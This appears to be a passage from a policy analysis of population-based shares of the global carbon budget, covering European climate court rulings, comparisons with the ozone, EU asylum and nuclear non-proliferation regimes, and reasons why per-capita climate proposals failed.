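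That figure came from a 2007 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scenario for limiting warming to 2°C, in which the Annex I countries as a group cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The government objected that the range applied only to the group. The court answered that every state must do "its part", since otherwise each could point to the others or to its own small share of the total. It added that the Netherlands had very high emissions per person, so there was no obvious reason for it to do less than the group.

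Emissions per person therefore helped to rule out a smaller cut but did not determine the cut's size. The court ordered a percentage cut from past emissions, which was closer to grandfathering than to equal shares.

The court could hardly have chosen equal shares under its own test. It held that dividing the effort is in principle a matter for politicians, and that judges may establish a country's "minimum fair share" only in clear-cut cases with broad international agreement. Climate conferences from 2010 to 2015 had repeatedly endorsed the range of 25 to 40 per cent. Governments had never come close to agreeing on shares by population, so a judge applying this test could not impose them without much broader international support.

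The Netherlands met the target, but Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt report in *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the government made little effort to carry out the 2015 order and that the pandemic and low gas prices helped it comply.

### Germany's 6.7 billion tonnes

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) considered a population-based carbon budget. A 2019 German law required emissions to fall to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The court had to decide whether this was enough under the constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The complainants included people in Bangladesh and Nepal, who wanted Germany to emit no more than 3.465 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, its share by population.

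The court used a larger figure from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a different panel from the WBGU. The council took a global budget that gave a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C and allotted Germany 1.1 per cent, its share of world population in 2016. This gave Germany 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The complainants' figure was probably lower because they wanted a limit of 1.5°C. The law allowed Germany to emit a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, which left less than 1 billion tonnes of the council's budget for all later years.

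The court nevertheless upheld the 2030 target. It observed that the global budget could conceivably be shared in other ways and that the constitution contained no exact rule, but its main reason was uncertainty about the size of the global budget. The IPCC put the uncertainty about the climate's response to emissions at 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 billion tonnes, about two thirds of its budget. The council's figure therefore could not serve as an "exact numerical benchmark".

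The judges held that Germany could not choose its contribution arbitrarily or escape its duty by arguing that nobody could determine its share. Parliament had to take the estimates into account, so the population share served as a rough benchmark.

The council's calculation also supported the part of the case that the complainants won. The court found that the law left too much of the burden until after 2030 and so threatened people's future freedom. By that calculation, the budget remaining after 2030 would barely last another year. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the cuts after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, but it still expressed its targets as percentages of 1990 emissions.

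### Switzerland's equal share

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court had to decide whether the policy violated the right to private and family life, which it interprets as including protection from serious environmental harm.

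The association calculated what Switzerland could emit under equal per-capita shares. As of 2020, the world could emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Switzerland's share was 440 million tonnes, or 0.11 per cent, which it would use up by about 2034 under its planned cuts. For an 83 per cent chance, its share was 330 million tonnes, which would last until about 2030.

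The association considered neither amount fair. It argued that a rich country had to do much more than keep to an equal share, and wanted Switzerland to cut its emissions by 160 to 200 per cent by 2030, partly through measures abroad. It used the per-capita estimate to show that Swiss policy failed even a lenient test.

Switzerland replied that there was no established method for calculating a national budget and that any fair share was subjective. It also argued that its emissions per person were within the international average. The association said this comparison was too favourable because most of the emissions attributable to Switzerland occurred abroad.

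The court ruled for the association in April 2024. It remarked that Switzerland's strategy allowed more emissions than "even" an equal per-capita approach would, but it based its finding of a violation on gaps in Swiss regulation. The country had missed its 2020 target, had no rules in force for 2025 to 2030, and had never quantified its emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise". The judges were convinced by the German court's reasoning that a state cannot call its national budget impossible to determine, but they left the details of method to each state. Here too, the court used equal shares as a benchmark to show how weak Swiss policy was, but not to define what Switzerland owed.

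Bähr (2025), the association's lead counsel, goes further in *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment*, arguing that every state bound by the ruling must calculate a fair share of the global budget for 1.5°C, and that the court hinted at a minimum stricter than equal shares. Before the hearing, the judges asked both sides how to assess each state's "fair share" of a global budget, which supports the first claim. The ruling itself supports it less, because the judges required limits in line with "national and/or global" commitments. The second claim depends largely on the word "even", which the court may have used only because the association had presented equal shares as the lenient option.

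### What Switzerland did next

Switzerland kept its targets. In September 2024 it reported a "carbon budget" to the Committee of Ministers, which represents European governments and supervises compliance with the court's judgments. The budget was 660 million tonnes for 2020 to 2050, counting all greenhouse gases, and was only the sum of the emissions Switzerland already planned. Bähr objects that a budget should establish a country's emissions limit before the government decides how much it wants to emit.

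In March 2025 the Committee refused to close the case. It noted that experts had arrived at a much smaller budget even with equal shares, the method most generous to Switzerland. The association and Greenpeace Switzerland had commissioned the experts, who used the methods of the European Union's scientific advisers. The table gives the experts' results for carbon dioxide.

| Basis for Switzerland's share | Left at the start of 2023 (million tonnes) | Used up |
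|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, counting from 2015 | 260 | by 2032, at current emissions |
| Equal shares, counting from 1990 | 90 | by the end of 2025, at current emissions |
| Adjusted for wealth, counting from 2015 | none | by 2020 |
| Adjusted for wealth, counting from 1990 | none | by 1999 |

Switzerland's plans imply emissions of about 530 million tonnes between 2023 and 2050, twice the largest of these budgets, although that total includes other greenhouse gases. The Committee invited Switzerland to show that its policy rested on a national carbon budget and that its method met the court's requirements, but did not prescribe any of the four methods. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee later found compliance still insufficient and requested another report in 2026.

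### The world court and Bonaire

Population mattered least in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they fail. No single country was on trial, so the court had no national budget to assess. It neither required per-capita shares nor used population to compare countries' efforts. But it said states must show the highest possible ambition, which gave national judges a legal standard for reviewing targets. A Dutch court drew on the opinion six months later.

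That case concerned Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Dutch law set targets of cutting emissions by 55 per cent by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. Greenpeace Netherlands wanted net zero by 2030, counting cuts the country financed abroad, and a national carbon budget based on the country's fair share. On 28 January 2026 the district court in The Hague ruled that the existing targets were insufficient.

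According to Verfassungsblog, the court counted two points about the sharing rule against the state. The state had not explained why it was fair for Dutch emissions per person to be well above the global carbon budget per person, and it had based its targets on grandfathering. But the court gave decisive weight to other failings, including the lack of interim targets after 2030 and of a clear national budget.

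The Dutch judges went further than the earlier courts because they in effect expected a government to justify emitting more than an equal share, but they did not specify what would count as a good justification. According to the Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, they rejected Greenpeace's figures and gave the state 18 months to put binding interim targets into law. De Jong and van Asselt doubt that the ruling gives the government enough guidance to set those targets. They also criticise the court for treating non-binding conference decisions as treaty obligations.

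The Dutch cabinet announced its appeal in the Bonaire climate case in an April 2026 letter to the Senate, *Hoger beroep Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026). The climate minister, Stientje van Veldhoven, cited "compelling legal reasons", according to BES Reporter's *State appeals court ruling in Bonaire climate case*. One ground is that international bodies already regulate emissions from aviation and shipping, so national targets need not cover them. The Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Cabinet Continues Appeal in Bonaire Climate Case Despite Growing Pressure* (2026) reported that the cabinet was still pursuing the appeal in May. Part of the ruling applies in the meantime. Some members of the Dutch parliament want to make it harder for interest groups to bring such cases.

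### Are population shares becoming law?

One can read the European rulings as gradual steps towards equal shares. In 2019 high emissions per person were a supporting argument. In 2021 the German parliament had to take a population-based budget into account, in 2024 Switzerland failed a per-capita test, and in 2026 the Netherlands had to explain why it exceeded its per-capita share. The courts also build on each other's rulings, and together they have rejected the main excuses: that a country is too small to matter, that nobody can calculate its share, and that a self-chosen target under the Paris Agreement is enough. If estimates of the global budget improve, the German court's main reason for not enforcing a national budget will weaken. A judge could then check whether a country's planned emissions fit within its population-based share.

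The opposing view is that these courts require a government only to state a national limit and defend it. The government could base that limit on wealth, past emissions or the cost of cuts instead of population. This is the better description of the law so far. The German court found no sharing rule in the constitution, the European court left the choice of method to each state, and the Dutch court sent the choice back to the government.

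Campaigners have little reason to ask European courts for equal per-person shares as the final rule, because most other fairness rules require more of rich countries. The Swiss association used equal shares as a minimum. Equal shares are more likely to become law as a minimum than as a complete way of dividing the global carbon budget.

Even a court that adopted equal shares could apply only part of a per-capita treaty. In the two-country example, a judge in A could order A to emit no more than 160 million tonnes a year, but could not give B an allowance of 640 million tonnes to use or sell, or hold B to that limit. A would have to pay B only if the court let A count emission cuts made abroad and A chose to buy them from B. The European Court of Human Rights can bind only members of the Council of Europe, and the United States, China and India are not members.

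## How agreements on ozone, refugees and nuclear weapons set national shares

States have accepted a few rules based on population outside the climate talks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time to comply if they consumed little per person. The European Union has twice passed laws that share out asylum seekers partly by population. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave special rights to states that had already tested a bomb, regardless of their population, yet nearly every country joined it.

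### Ozone and the 0.3-kilogram threshold

The Montreal Protocol phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the talks, and early on Canada proposed something close to a per-capita entitlement. Canada's text of October 1986, UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons or Other Ozone-Modifying Substances* (1986), set a global limit of 812,000 tonnes a year and divided it among all countries, a quarter by population and three quarters by gross national product (GNP). All the figures were open to negotiation.

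In the two-country example, A has a fifth of the population. If its people are eight times as rich as B's, it has two thirds of the GNP. Canada's formula would give A 55 per cent of the limit, compared with 60 per cent under grandfathering and 20 per cent under equal shares.

At a session in Geneva that December, an expert from a developing country objected that the formula discriminated against countries with a low GNP and that its population element did not make up for this. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), Canada's delegate replied that the limits would at first be hardest on the main producers. Other delegates liked national emission limits in principle but thought them impractical, partly because CFCs can escape long after they are made.

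Population came up again in Vienna in February 1987. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session mentions an expert who wanted national limits to depend on a country's size and population, regardless of how industrialised it was. A working group also considered letting developing countries increase their use to the world average per person.

By April, Canada was proposing a special article for "low consuming countries" instead. The version in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session exempted countries that consumed less than either 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms a person, for either five or ten years. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) still left both choices open in July. In Montreal that September, governments settled on 0.3 kilograms and ten years.

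The figure probably came from bargaining, since it was higher than either of the July options. It was also higher than the world average. UNEP estimated world consumption in 1986 at about 1.14 million tonnes, or 0.23 kilograms for each of the world's 4.9 billion people. India and China, the two most populous countries, had little part in the choice. Neither was on the attendance list at any of the three preparatory sessions, and at the last one Ghana's representative complained that very few experts from developing countries were taking part.

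### Why the threshold was not an entitlement

The threshold determines when a developing country must start cutting, whereas a per-capita entitlement would determine how much it may use. The current clause, set out in UNEP's *Article 5*, lets a developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms a person delay its cuts by ten years, provided it stays below that level. When the cuts begin, the country must measure them from the lower of its average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms a person.

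Suppose B, with 400 million people, consumes 20,000 tonnes a year. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person lets it go up to 120,000 tonnes. If it averages only 40,000 tonnes in 1995–97, its cuts start from 40,000, and it loses the other 80,000 and cannot sell them to A. Under a per-capita entitlement of 0.3 kilograms, B would hold all 120,000 tonnes, to use or to sell. Because the cuts start from the 1995–97 average, B also has a reason to consume more in those years.

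The Montreal Protocol based industrialised countries' limits on their 1986 levels, so population hardly affected them. Gallagher, in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, describes a freeze at those levels from July 1990 and a cut of 20 per cent by 1994, to be increased later to 50 per cent. As an exception, countries with factories already under construction, chiefly the Soviet Union, could add the new output to their 1986 level if they consumed no more than 0.5 kilograms a person.

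When governments later extended the Protocol to the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, they based developing countries' limits for those chemicals on past consumption alone, with no per-capita figure.

### What India and China obtained in 1990

India and China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. If both had joined and increased their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals to the permitted 0.3 kilograms a person, they would have used about 555,000 tonnes a year, nearly half of what the world used in 1986. Argentina had told the Vienna session that industrialised countries caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution. On that estimate, halving those countries' consumption would save around 460,000 tonnes a year, a saving that India and China could have cancelled while complying with the treaty.

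Developing countries used this position to ask for money and technology. In 1989 UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, urged the treaty's members to clarify how they would help developing countries (UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). The members set up a fund in London in June 1990 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The fund pays the extra ("incremental") costs of giving up the chemicals. In the climate talks in 1991, India asked rich countries to pay incremental costs too.

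The London meeting also linked developing countries' duties to these payments. Article 5 now recognises that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and other members cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. But *Equity Lessons from Multilateral Regimes for the New Climate Agreement* (Joffe, Waskow and colleagues, 2013) points out that the wording does not explicitly release any country from an obligation.

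India and China gained some control over how the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund spends its money. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries, so either group can block a decision. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Other countries paid them to give up chemicals they had barely begun to use, but neither received a share of a global limit.

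Giving up CFCs proved easier than expected. DuPont, a major American producer, had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Within a few years, the world had cut its CFC consumption by 40 per cent, and substitute technologies existed for almost every use (UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*). Joffe and colleagues conclude that the ten-year delay for developing countries became almost irrelevant, because those countries soon wanted the new technology too.

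### The European Union's relocation formula

In 2015 about 1.26 million people applied for asylum in the European Union for the first time. EU rules usually made the country where a person first arrived responsible for the application, which placed a heavy burden on Greece and Italy. In July, governments tried to share out 40,000 people through voluntary pledges but offered only about 32,000 places. In September the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a formula for relocating another 120,000.

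The formula gave population and total GDP a weight of 40 per cent each. Past asylum applications and unemployment had a weight of 10 per cent each, and high levels of either reduced a country's share. A larger GDP increased a country's obligation, whereas in Canada's ozone proposal a larger GNP increased its allowance.

Interior ministers adopted the scheme on 22 September 2015 by qualified majority, which normally requires 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it and Finland abstained, but it still bound them. No climate treaty gives a majority of states, or of the world's people, similar power to impose a national share.

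The European Court of Auditors later counted 34,705 people relocated, 21,999 from Greece and 12,706 from Italy. This was 22 per cent of the 160,000 originally planned and 35 per cent of the roughly 98,000 places that governments were legally committed to provide. The lower figure was set after excluding 54,000 places meant for people in Hungary, which had refused to take part as a country needing help.

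Refusals account for only part of the shortfall. Hungary and Poland took nobody, the Czech Republic took 12 people and Slovakia took 16. But the scheme was also open only to nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, and arrivals in Greece fell steeply after an agreement with Turkey in March 2016.

Slovakia and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the scheme. They argued, among other things, that EU leaders had promised to decide by consensus. In September 2017 the court dismissed their case, ruling that such a promise could not change the voting rule in the EU treaties. Poland, which supported them, argued that the quotas put too great a burden on ethnically homogeneous countries, and the court rejected that argument too.

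In April 2020 the court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law by refusing to take their shares. The scheme had ended two and a half years earlier, so the ruling led to no relocations or fines.

### Paying instead of taking people in

The EU's Asylum and Migration Management Regulation, which has applied since mid-2026, simplifies the formula to 50 per cent population and 50 per cent GDP. If A and B were members and A's GDP per person were eight times B's, A would be responsible for 43 of every 100 places assigned to the two, although it has only 20 per cent of their combined population.

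The law lets each government choose whether to take people in, pay about €20,000 for each person it does not take, or provide other help such as staff and equipment. The starting point for a full year is 30,000 relocations and €600 million. For 2026, a partial year, governments agreed on 21,000 relocations or €420 million. Countries facing heavy migration may ask to contribute less.

The option to pay makes the quota resemble a tradable emissions allowance, though at a fixed price. It also removes the duty to admit people chosen under someone else's formula, which the governments that voted against the 2015 scheme had disliked most. But Hungary and Poland voted against the new law in 2024, and ministers adopted it by majority, as they had the 2015 scheme.

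### The nuclear cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into two groups by date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose first test was in October 1964. The treaty allows them to keep their weapons for the time being and forbids every other member to acquire any.

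The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an extreme form of grandfathering. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. Britain, with 55 million people, qualified, and India, with over 500 million, did not. A country that tested later can't join the group unless the treaty is amended to change the date, and each of the five can veto an amendment.

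The other states received three main promises in return. They kept an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and were to have access to the necessary technology. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. They also agreed to offer others, cheaply, the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which were then a fashionable idea for digging canals and harbours. Along with the technology, the other states had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the treaty does not require of the five nuclear powers.

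Countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had more reason to expect that their neighbours would do the same, a benefit nobody had to pay for. For West Germany and Japan, American protection partly substituted for weapons of their own.

India had neither advantage. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, already had the bomb and was in the privileged group. In 1967 Indian envoys sought security guarantees in Moscow, Washington and London, but got none that satisfied their government.

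India also objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on principle. In 1965 it had helped draft a UN resolution calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India argued that the treaty failed this test because it stopped new countries from getting weapons but did not stop the five nuclear states from building more. The number of warheads worldwide rose from under 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

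India wanted the same nuclear rules for every state, not a number of warheads in proportion to its population. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, tested weapons in 1998 and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell it civilian equipment anyway. That year Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's climate envoy compared the American position on emissions to the treaty.

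### How the three agreements compare

| | Montreal Protocol | EU relocation, 2015 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for national shares | Past consumption, with a delay for low consumption per person | Mainly population and GDP | A nuclear test before 1967 |
| Transfers | Up to $240 million in the first three years | €6,000 from the EU budget for each person taken in | No fixed payments |
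| Could a majority impose a limit or share on a member that voted against it? | Only to tighten existing cuts | Yes | No |
| Substitutes | New chemicals | None until the option to pay in 2026 | An ally's protection, for some |
| Compliance | Consumption down 98% by 2011 | 22% of planned relocations | Few new nuclear states, but no disarmament by the five |

The ozone payments were small compared with those in the climate proposals. Even with China and India included, the ozone fund cost about $80 million a year, or about ten cents per person in the countries that paid. Under equal per-capita shares of carbon dioxide, each person in A would pay $160 a year. It is hard to believe that governments would have been as generous to India and China over CFCs if the bill had been 1,600 times as large.

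Even a small share could meet opposition. Slovakia, a country of 5.4 million, went to court over a refugee scheme that assigned it about 800 people. Its government objected less to the number than to having other countries set it.

A majority set the EU's refugee shares over the objections of four countries, and the scheme had the worst compliance of the three agreements. Bad luck with the timing of arrivals was partly to blame, but three governments refused to comply even though they belonged to a union with its own court and budget, which a climate conference lacks. Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten existing cuts by a vote that binds the minority, but such a vote could not bind India or China until each had chosen to join.

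Each treaty had its own way of penalising countries that stayed out or disobeyed. The Montreal Protocol required members to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country outside it risked losing its supplies and its export markets. Joffe and colleagues report an argument that the fund made this threat seem fair, because poor countries could get help before anyone punished them. By 2011 developing countries had cut their consumption of these chemicals by over 87 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012).

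The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections, and a member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. The treaty has still kept most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, without allocating anything by population. It probably worked because most members had no nuclear weapons to give up and feared their neighbours' weapons more than they wanted their own.

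## Why the per-capita proposals failed

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a per-capita climate treaty would make its most powerful members pay for something they already do, so the obvious explanation for its failure is that it would have cost them too much. Five other explanations are that states facing a loss could refuse to join, that governments feared creating property rights in the atmosphere, that developing countries were divided, that negotiators called whatever suited them fair, and that equal shares actually are unfair. Nearly all of these contain some truth, but few are enough to explain the failure on their own.

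### What equal shares would cost today

The world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO₂ emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is 4.6 tonnes for each of about 8.3 billion people.

Suppose a treaty capped emissions at this year's level and divided them among countries by population. The table shows what four large emitters would pay or receive. Emissions are in billions of tonnes, and the figures for the United States, the European Union and India are rough and come from GlobeChart's *CO₂ Emissions by Country*.

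| | Emissions | Equal share | At $50 a tonne | At $100 a tonne | Per person at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.0 | 1.6 | pays $170 billion | pays $340 billion | pays $490 |
| China | 12.2 | 6.5 | pays $285 billion | pays $570 billion | pays $200 |
| European Union | 2.3 | 2.1 | pays $10 billion | pays $20 billion | pays $20 |
| India | 3.2 | 6.8 | receives $180 billion | receives $360 billion | receives $120 |

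Total American foreign aid came to about $63 billion in 2024, before the Trump administration closed the main aid agency. Equal per-capita shares would cost the United States nearly three times as much at a carbon price of $50 a tonne, and more than five times as much at $100. That would also exceed the climate finance that all rich countries together provide. *Equity, Emissions Allowance Trading and the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Rose, Wei and colleagues, 2017) cites an official figure for this finance of $57 billion a year in 2013–14, which critics thought too high because it included loans at market rates. The reported total had reached about $116 billion by 2022.

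Under equal per-capita entitlements, the United States would have spent most of its money on other countries' allowances. In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009) estimated what different rules would cost in 2020 if the world cut its emissions by 15 per cent at a price of about $22 a tonne. Equal per-capita shares would have cost the United States 0.69 per cent of its GDP, or about $121 billion in 2000 dollars. The paper's data imply that about $10 billion of this would have paid for cuts at home and $111 billion for other countries' allowances. The worldwide cuts would have cost only $53 billion in total. Under a rule of equal percentage cuts, the United States would have paid about $13 billion.

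Trading makes climate policy much cheaper, as economists often reply, but countries can get that saving without equal per-capita shares. They can trade from any starting allocation, including the targets they chose for themselves. Rose and Wei's group estimated that trading could reduce the cost of meeting the first Paris pledges from $1.71 trillion to $0.4 trillion.

If the size of the bill had decided the matter, cheaper proposals should have done better. Some did. Rich countries agreed to the ozone fund, which cost about ten cents a person each year. Canada, on the other hand, left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 to avoid buying C$14 billion of carbon credits, as Méjean, Lecocq and Mulugetta (2015) recount in *Equity, burden sharing and development pathways*. That was about C$400 for each Canadian, to be paid once, and Canada had agreed to its target in the first place. (Many people also considered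 the credits illegitimate, because they came from Russia's economic collapse and not from any effort to cut emissions.)

The prospect of large payments explains other cases less well. Contraction and convergence would have kept payments small for years, but governments never negotiated over it. The equity reference framework of 2013 required no payments, yet the United States and Japan opposed it. They may have feared that it would lead to demands for payment later. India's 1991 draft had no tradable quotas, although a common ceiling without trading would have forced the United States to make cuts that cost even more than buying allowances.

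It is also unclear whether voters would refuse to pay. Fabre (2023) describes a scheme that would sell emission permits and give every adult in the world an equal share of the revenue, about $30 a month. A typical American would lose $85 a month. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Large global majority wants ambitious world wide carbon pricing*, three quarters of respondents in the European Union and more than half in the United States supported such a scheme, knowing their own country would lose money.

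*Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), a World Inequality Lab working paper, summarises tests of whether respondents gave generous answers to please an interviewer. There was no sign that they did. Six in ten preferred a political programme that included the scheme to one that did not, and most were willing to sign a petition. But support fell by 11 percentage points after respondents read an invented report of negative media coverage. A drop of that size would erase a narrow American majority, and a real campaign against the scheme would last longer than one article. Politicians may overestimate public hostility to such payments, but the surveys are weak evidence that 67 senators could safely vote for them.

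### The right to refuse

A large bill stops a treaty only if the country that owes the money can refuse to join. The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental treaties around this problem in the 1990s. Since nobody can force a state to join, a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. Leaving is tempting because a country that leaves still benefits from everyone else's cuts. Barrett concluded that treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little more than their members would have achieved anyway.

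In the two-country example, suppose that each tonne cut prevents $20 of climate damage in A and $20 in B, and costs $25 on average. Neither country would cut emissions alone. If both cut by a fifth, emissions fall by 200 million tonnes, which is worth $4 billion to each country. A spends $3 billion on its cuts, for a net gain of $1 billion, while B spends $2 billion and gains $2 billion.

Equal shares would also make A pay B $16 billion, leaving A $15 billion worse off than with no treaty. A would gain from joining only if each tonne cut prevented more than $95 of damage in A alone. Even under grandfathering, A may stay out. If A expects B to cut its 80 million tonnes regardless, A gets $1.6 billion of benefits at no cost by staying out, more than the $1 billion it gains by joining.

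The American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that any realistic treaty must leave every state better off by that state's own reckoning. In their view, rich countries may well owe poor ones a great deal but should pay it separately, because including the debt in a climate treaty would prevent any agreement. They accept that big emitters such as the United States and China might need payments to join, possibly even from the poor countries that climate change threatens most.

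The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who debated Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), compares such payments to extortion, since a country that harms others would collect money for stopping. He and other theorists of justice also object to measuring each state's gain from the present situation, because doing so treats its current emissions as an entitlement, which advocates of equal shares deny. Governments also do not always act on narrow self-interest. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto after President Bush had rejected it, when they could have let it collapse.

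These are good reasons not to treat Posner and Weisbach's condition as a principle of justice, but they are much weaker objections to it as an explanation of why the proposals failed. A country can refuse to join a treaty even when refusing is wrong, and the costs that Europe and Japan accepted under Kyoto were far smaller than what the United States would have paid under equal per-capita shares.

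A compromise between rules does not solve the problem. At the 2001 conference in Washington where Nancy Kete attacked per-capita rights, Benito Müller presented a scheme that amounted to a global vote. EcoEquity reported that he assumed people in rich countries would vote for grandfathering and people in poor ones for equal shares, and weighted the two rules by the result. In the two-country example, A has a fifth of the voters, so it would get 224 million tonnes (a fifth of the 480 it would get under grandfathering plus four fifths of the 160 it would get under equal shares). It would still owe B $12.8 billion a year and would have no reason to take part in the vote.

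Removing countries' power to veto a rule can get it adopted, but they may still disobey it. For example, three European Union governments refused to take their shares of asylum seekers under a rule they could not veto.

A treaty can also penalise countries that refuse to join, as the Montreal Protocol did by banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with them. Jan Pronk, the Dutch minister who chaired the climate talks, hinted at a similar penalty in 2001, warning that American companies might lose access to markets abroad. In Fabre's scheme, countries that stay out could face tariffs, and the scheme would start once countries with more than 60 per cent of world emissions had joined. China emits 32 per cent and the United States about 13 per cent, which leaves 55 per cent for everyone else. The scheme therefore could not start unless China or the United States, the two countries that would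 pay the most, agreed to join.

### Property in the atmosphere

Rich and poor countries both worried about emission rights, for opposite reasons. Kete told the Washington conference that talk of per-capita rights seemed "mainly aimed at redistributing global wealth". At Kyoto, developing countries feared that tradable targets would turn rich countries' past emissions into an asset.

Fear of creating property rights in emissions does not seem to have been decisive. If it had been, governments would probably have accepted shares that could not be sold more readily than shares that could. But they rejected India's ceiling in 1991, when it involved no trading, and in 2001 they made Kyoto allowances tradable while denying that anyone had a right to emit. They were evidently willing to create something very like property, provided that no text described it as property.

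Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou replied to Kete that nobody had proposed permanent rights, since later conferences could revise the global limit and the duties attached to each share. This answers the objection, but equal shares that can be revised are worth less to the countries that would gain from them. India, for example, could not safely plan around $180 billion a year if the next conference might halve it.

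At Kyoto the fear made emissions trading harder to agree on, but it changed the treaty's wording more than its substance.

### Developing countries with different bills

Developing countries disagreed about equal per-capita shares long before rich countries had to reject the idea. India dropped it because its own bloc would not adopt it, so this disagreement explains the failure in 1991 better than any account that starts with the United States.

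Division among developing countries is a less convincing explanation for the following decades, because they did not get what they wanted when they were united either. The whole bloc backed Brazil's 1997 plan to fine rich countries, but those countries turned the fine into a way of buying credits. A united demand for equal shares, which were worth far more money, would almost certainly have met the same resistance.

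Since then, China has also gained a reason to reject equal per-capita entitlements. It would now owe more than the United States in total, though less than half as much per person. India and China could still agree on counting emissions since 1850, but a treaty that divided only current emissions would move money from China to India. At $50 a tonne, China's payments would cover India's entire income from the scheme and leave about $100 billion for other countries.

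### What delegates told researchers

Several surveys have tested whether negotiators favour the rule that costs their country least. In 2004 Lange and colleagues emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy and received 230 replies. They asked respondents how strongly they expected four parties to the talks to support each of four rules, and compared the answers with the projected cost of each rule. In the table, the first number is the cost in 2020 as a percentage of GDP (a minus sign means a gain), and the second is the percentage of respondents who expected high or very high support.

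| | Equal per-capita shares | Equal percentage cuts | Costs in proportion to emissions | Costs in proportion to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.69 / 36 | 0.07 / 61 | 0.06 / 41 | 0.06 / 30 |
| Russia | 0.75 / 31 | 0.05 / 54 | 0.08 / 43 | 0.06 / 53 |
| European Union | 0.33 / 40 | 0.06 / 51 | 0.04 / 78 | 0.06 / 56 |
| G-77 and China | −0.42 / 60 | 0.04 / 29 | 0.06 / 61 | 0.06 / 66 |

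Higher costs went with lower expected support for the United States, Russia and the European Union, but this link was not statistically significant for the G-77 and China. The bloc would have gained nearly $200 billion under equal shares and lost money under every other rule, yet respondents expected it to support two of those other rules just as strongly. Lange and colleagues suggest that the bloc was too mixed to have a single interest, which is consistent with what happened in 1991.

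Each side also saw less self-interest in its own position than the other side did. Among respondents from the G-77 and China, 75 per cent thought self-interest played an important role in their bloc's position, compared with 97 per cent of respondents from the European Union. For the European Union's position, the figures were 71 per cent among respondents from the G-77 and China and 52 per cent among those from the European Union.

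The survey measured what people believed about governments rather than what governments did, which is an important weakness. Someone who assumes that states are selfish will guess that the United States dislikes an expensive rule, so the correlation will appear even if the guess is wrong. Only 18 per cent of respondents who gave their role had negotiated at a climate conference.

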